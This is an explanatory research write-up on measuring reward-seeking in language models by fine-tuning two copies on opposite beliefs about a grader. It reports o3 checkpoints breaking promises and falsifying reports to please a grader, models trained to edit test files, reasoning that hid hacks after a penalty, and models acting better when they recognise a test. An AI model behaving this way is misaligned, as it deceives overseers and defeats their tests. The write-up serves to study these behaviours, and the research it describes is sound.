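Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and count only models that represent a grader, which may be the scoring process in training, the scorer in a test, or a monitor watching the model in use. Their definition covers a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants it to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. Reward-seeking also depends on the setting. A model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training but rely on habits of pleasing users in ordinary chat.

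Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend, though people often confuse the two. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) shows that each can occur without the other. A boat-racing program that learned to spin in circles for points hacked its reward, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. A language model that considers hard-coding the answers to some unit tests, and refrains because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its code may look just like the work of a model that never considered cheating, so a low rate of cheating is not enough to tell whether a model is seeking reward.

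The model's written reasoning does not reliably reveal its motive. In tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so some of those actions came without any such reasoning. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's activations showed signs of awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned.

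### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

If a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, changing those beliefs should change the behaviour. The easiest way to test this is to describe the grader in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers. A late o3 checkpoint gave an even number.

A prompt can also reveal that it is a test. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. A model that served users would do this, but so would a reward-seeker that expected the evaluators to approve. Some of the claims, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on one style of loop, are so odd that a model would probably not believe them if it read them in a prompt.

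Højmark and colleagues therefore train the beliefs in, using contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to Python code with double quotation marks.
2. A language model extracts separate facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. These come to about 10 million tokens.
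3. The researchers produce a matching set about another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, which prefers single quotation marks.
4. They fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets together, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses double quotation marks.

The documents describe only what each authority wants. If they also described AI models following those wishes, the copies might simply imitate them.

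The researchers added the second authority because of a problem in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required list comprehensions, a compact alternative to loops. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and changed its code. Similarly, a caring agent that learns the grader rewards consolation might reasonably conclude that users want more of it. Giving the second authority the opposite preference blocks that inference.

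The result is a gap in log-odds. If R is the share of valid replies with a feature f, such as double quotation marks, then:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, other authority doesn't) − logit R(other authority wants f, grader doesn't)

Here logit R is the log-odds of R. A positive gap means the model follows the grader. Log-odds are useful when a behaviour is already so common or so rare that its rate has little room to move. Rates of 90% and 95% give a gap of 0.75, almost as large as the 0.81 for rates of 40% and 60%.

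### Models with known aims

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one users and one OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for that authority, kept the attempts in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the results.

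On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three versions. The grader-pleasing version, for example, used list comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader favoured them and users favoured loops than when the preferences were reversed. On three other kinds of coding task, however, the user-pleasing version followed the grader's preferences slightly more than the users'.

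The researchers give several reasons for this failure, including that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and that the user-pleasing version had learned its aim less thoroughly than the other versions had learned theirs. These reasons are plausible, and the user-pleasing version had at least moved towards users compared with the original model. But the researchers offered these reasons after seeing the result, and the reasons suggest that the method is better at detecting a change between two related models than at ranking the authorities for a single model. Tracking a trait through training mainly requires comparing related models. Differences in how persuasive the documents are should also matter less in that comparison, because every checkpoint learns from the same documents.

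### Promises and code style in o3

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The results therefore describe what that kind of training does by itself, not how the released o3 behaves.

The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law used as a control. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

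The other authorities serve as a control. Later checkpoints might learn more from the documents, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, but either effect should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but weaker and less certain on real-world programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

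Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and must then either keep its word or break it to complete the coding job. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

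| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The same late checkpoint would therefore keep its promise in 91% or 13% of attempts, depending on what it had learned about the grader. Someone who tested only the copy that expected a reward for honesty would probably conclude that the model was honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

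The researchers chose one transcript as an illustration. In it, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader ran unit tests and would fail an incomplete job. It decided to make the promise and break it, and called this "explicit deception".

Before it learned from the documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often than either copy did afterwards. It wasn't reliably honest then, so the table doesn't show the model losing honesty it once had. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more salient whichever authority wanted it. At the late checkpoint, the copy that expected a reward for completion stayed close to its original rate. The documents evidently did more than change beliefs about the grader, so the 40% and 24% are poor estimates of how the early checkpoint would normally behave.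 The difference between the copies is more informative, since both read about honesty.

The honesty test is also less well controlled than the style tests, because it only included conflicts between the grader and the leadership. It can't show whether a conflict between, say, users and the leadership would have had a stable effect through training. All the o3 results come from one run of one model family, so another run might have produced a different trend.

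Some people doubt that o3 cares about reward. *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* presents the view that o3 wants to "solve the task", and only in certain coding contexts. A simple drive to finish the task would not explain the 9%, because breaking the promise was still the way to finish it, and the leadership now wanted it finished. But o3 might define the task by the grader's criteria. The experiment can't distinguish this from wanting reward, though in either case the model's honesty depends on whether the grader's criteria include it.

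### Models trained to cheat

The o3 results show a trend during training but don't isolate its cause. Comparing original models with versions trained to cheat gives better evidence that a particular kind of reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding problems that the models could pass by editing the test files, and both learned to do so. Højmark and colleagues then used the same documents as before, setting OpenAI's grader against each of the three other authorities.

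On short Python tasks, the average gap for list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something more general than editing them. The effect may be smaller in Kimi partly because of the documents, since a model from another company has less reason to act on OpenAI's preferences. Redwood had also noticed that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster. However, both models received reward for behaviour their developers did not intend, so the size of the increase is weak evidence about training in which the grader catches most cheating.

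*Why do models task game?* offers some evidence from another model family too. Task gaming roughly means aiming to pass a task without doing what was intended. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, how capable the grader was, and whether partial success earned points.

### Why Olmo 3 gave a different answer

In a project for ARENA, a training course in AI safety research, vigji tried to reproduce the o3 result in Olmo 3. The project, published in December 2026, compared checkpoints from before and after RLVR and found no sign that this stage had turned Olmo into a reward-seeker.

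The kind of reward is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. According to *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, Olmo's coding reward came from running its programs on test cases, and Redwood's models learned to favour the grader from the same kind of reward. The amount of training is a more likely explanation, because o3 probably went through far more reinforcement learning than Olmo. Olmo also went through preference optimisation just before RLVR, and it is probably a smaller model with a less developed concept of a grader.

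The method itself may have worked less well on Olmo. OpenAI retrained all of o3's weights on the documents, whereas vigji published adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Adapters were enough for gpt-oss-120b, but Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean that the model doesn't seek reward or that the set-up was poor.

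The set-up can fail if the model learns a belief but doesn't use it. In the researchers' early experiments, models answered direct questions about the documents correctly but often ignored the information when writing code. The standard method puts a tag at the start of each document and mixes in ordinary text, so that models don't keep bringing up their new beliefs. The researchers removed both to make the beliefs easier to recall, but recall was still low on some tasks.

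*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives an example of trained beliefs having less effect than a prompt. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. In MacDiarmid's experiments, a similar explanation in the training prompts had prevented most of the wider misbehaviour that came with learning to cheat. Training on the documents did not have this effect. The main recipe kept the tag and the ordinary text, which may have made the belief less available, although the researchers also tried other mixtures.

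To make the Olmo result more convincing, a researcher could train a version of Olmo to please graders and check that the same documents and adapters reveal this behavior. If they do, the null result would be evidence that Olmo's own training did not teach it to please graders. The next model to test would be Olmo 3.1, whose 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had about three more weeks of RLVR than its predecessor, with the same data at every stage. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested about twice as often after the longer training.

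### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bharadwaj and Kirk measured how often Olmo 3 mentioned being tested on five safety benchmarks, using checkpoints from every stage of training. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. SFT raised it substantially, DPO lowered it sharply, and RLVR raised it again.

Something similar seems to have happened with o3. *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* (Zhong Junbo, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, cites a count by Apollo Research in which the rate at which the model explicitly recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the run.

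An agent's trait score can rise because the agent gets better at recognising tests, even if the trait hasn't changed. Suppose an agent consoles distressed users in 95% of replies when it recognises a test and 70% when it doesn't. If it recognises 10% of the test prompts at one checkpoint, its score is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 70%, or 72.5%. If it recognises half of them at a later checkpoint, its score is 82.5%. The score has risen by ten points, but users outside the test would see no difference.

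Bharadwaj and Kirk cite work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute showing that models that say they think they are being tested look safer on tests than they otherwise would.

However, a model's recognition of a test doesn't establish its motive. A caring agent might notice that the thesis writer is probably fictional and console them anyway, in case they are real. Researchers can't remove the problem by discarding every reply that mentions a test, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. The remaining prompts would also tend to be more realistic, and they may be easier or harder for other reasons.

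Models may behave better when they recognise a test, and contrastive fine-tuning partly corrects for this. The researcher fine-tunes two copies of a model to hold different beliefs about what the grader wants, then gives both the same test. If the copies recognise the test equally often, most of the improvement from recognising it cancels out when the researcher compares them. The remaining difference is the effect of their beliefs about the grader.

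The cancellation is imperfect because a checkpoint that reasons about tests more often may also recall the documents about graders more often, which would widen its gap. Højmark and colleagues considered several alternative explanations for the o3 trend, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none adequately accounted for it. They are less confident about future models, which might detect that their beliefs have been altered and hide how they would otherwise behave.

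### Training against the measure

A score can become misleading when a model recognises a test, and also when training acts on the score itself, as in the Google run where an accidental penalty taught a model not to mention its shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to hacking became rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. A search for those terms would therefore have suggested that cheating was falling when it was probably rising.

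The share of hacks that were silent more than tripled. If the total number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features that suggest hacking did, then the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, and the number of admitted hacks fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related terms.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's explanation, because it suggests that learning to code better or training for longer is unlikely to have made the model stop mentioning hacking.

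If a developer uses the same judge to track an agent's concern for users and to provide part of the agent's reward, training will favour whatever that judge scores highly. That may include stock apologies as well as real help, and the developer can't tell from a rising score which of them increased. The developer needs at least one measure of concern that never influences training, even indirectly through decisions about which checkpoint to keep.

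The contrastive test could lose its value in the same way. A reader of the forum post on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* asked whether the test works partly because nobody yet uses such tests as a training reward. If developers began rewarding small gaps on the test, models might learn to discount documents about graders while still trying to satisfy graders.

### A proposed test for care

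The same reader asked whether the method could measure other tendencies, such as sycophancy, and Højmark and colleagues think that it could be used more widely. The following design for concern is a proposal. At the SFT checkpoint and at several points during reinforcement learning, a researcher would train two copies of the coding agent on opposite beliefs:

- One copy learns that the grader gives higher scores to replies that attend to a distressed user, while the company's leadership wants only the code.
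- The other learns that the grader scores only the code and deducts points for anything extra, while the leadership wants replies that attend to the user.

Setting the grader's preferences against users' preferences, as some of the coding-style tests did, would be a mistake here, because a caring agent has a good reason to stop consoling distressed users if it learns they would rather not be consoled. Both sets of documents should state, in the same words, that such users appreciate a kind reply and benefit from it. Neither set should depict an AI consoling anyone or include examples that resemble the test tasks.

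Both copies would then receive coding tasks from users in distress, including the thesis writer. The researcher would record how often each copy consoles the user and, separately, how often it takes a costly protective step such as copying the damaged disk first. The invented figures below show some results that might follow for consolation:

| Checkpoint and outcome | Grader rewards concern | Grader scores only code | Gap in log-odds |
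|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 92% | 86% | 0.6 |
| After RL, concern kept | 90% | 83% | 0.6 |
| After RL, concern depends on the grader | 93% | 35% | 3.2 |
| After RL, concern mostly gone | 30% | 24% | 0.3 |

If the test measured only the copy that expects a reward for concern, the agent whose concern depends on the grader would look best. The gap between copies shows that dependence, but it has to be read together with the rates, because an agent that rarely consoles anyone, whatever it expects the grader to reward, has the smallest gap in the table. A high rate of consolation among copies that expect to lose points for it, with little change from the SFT checkpoint, would support retention.

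With 300 independent replies from each copy, the margin of error on each gap would be about 0.4 to 0.5. That is small enough to distinguish a gap of 3.2 from one of 0.6, but not 0.3 from 0.6. The margin doesn't account for differences between fine-tuning runs, so the researcher should train several copies for each belief.

Three further controls would address problems that arose with o3 and Olmo. Documents in which the leadership and a fictional law conflict would show whether later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to documents about any authority. Copies trained on the earlier documents about quotation marks would show whether reading about distressed users makes an agent kinder regardless of who wants it to be kind. Finally, a version of the agent trained to please graders should produce a large gap. If it doesn't, a small gap in the ordinary agent can't count as evidence of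 concern for users.
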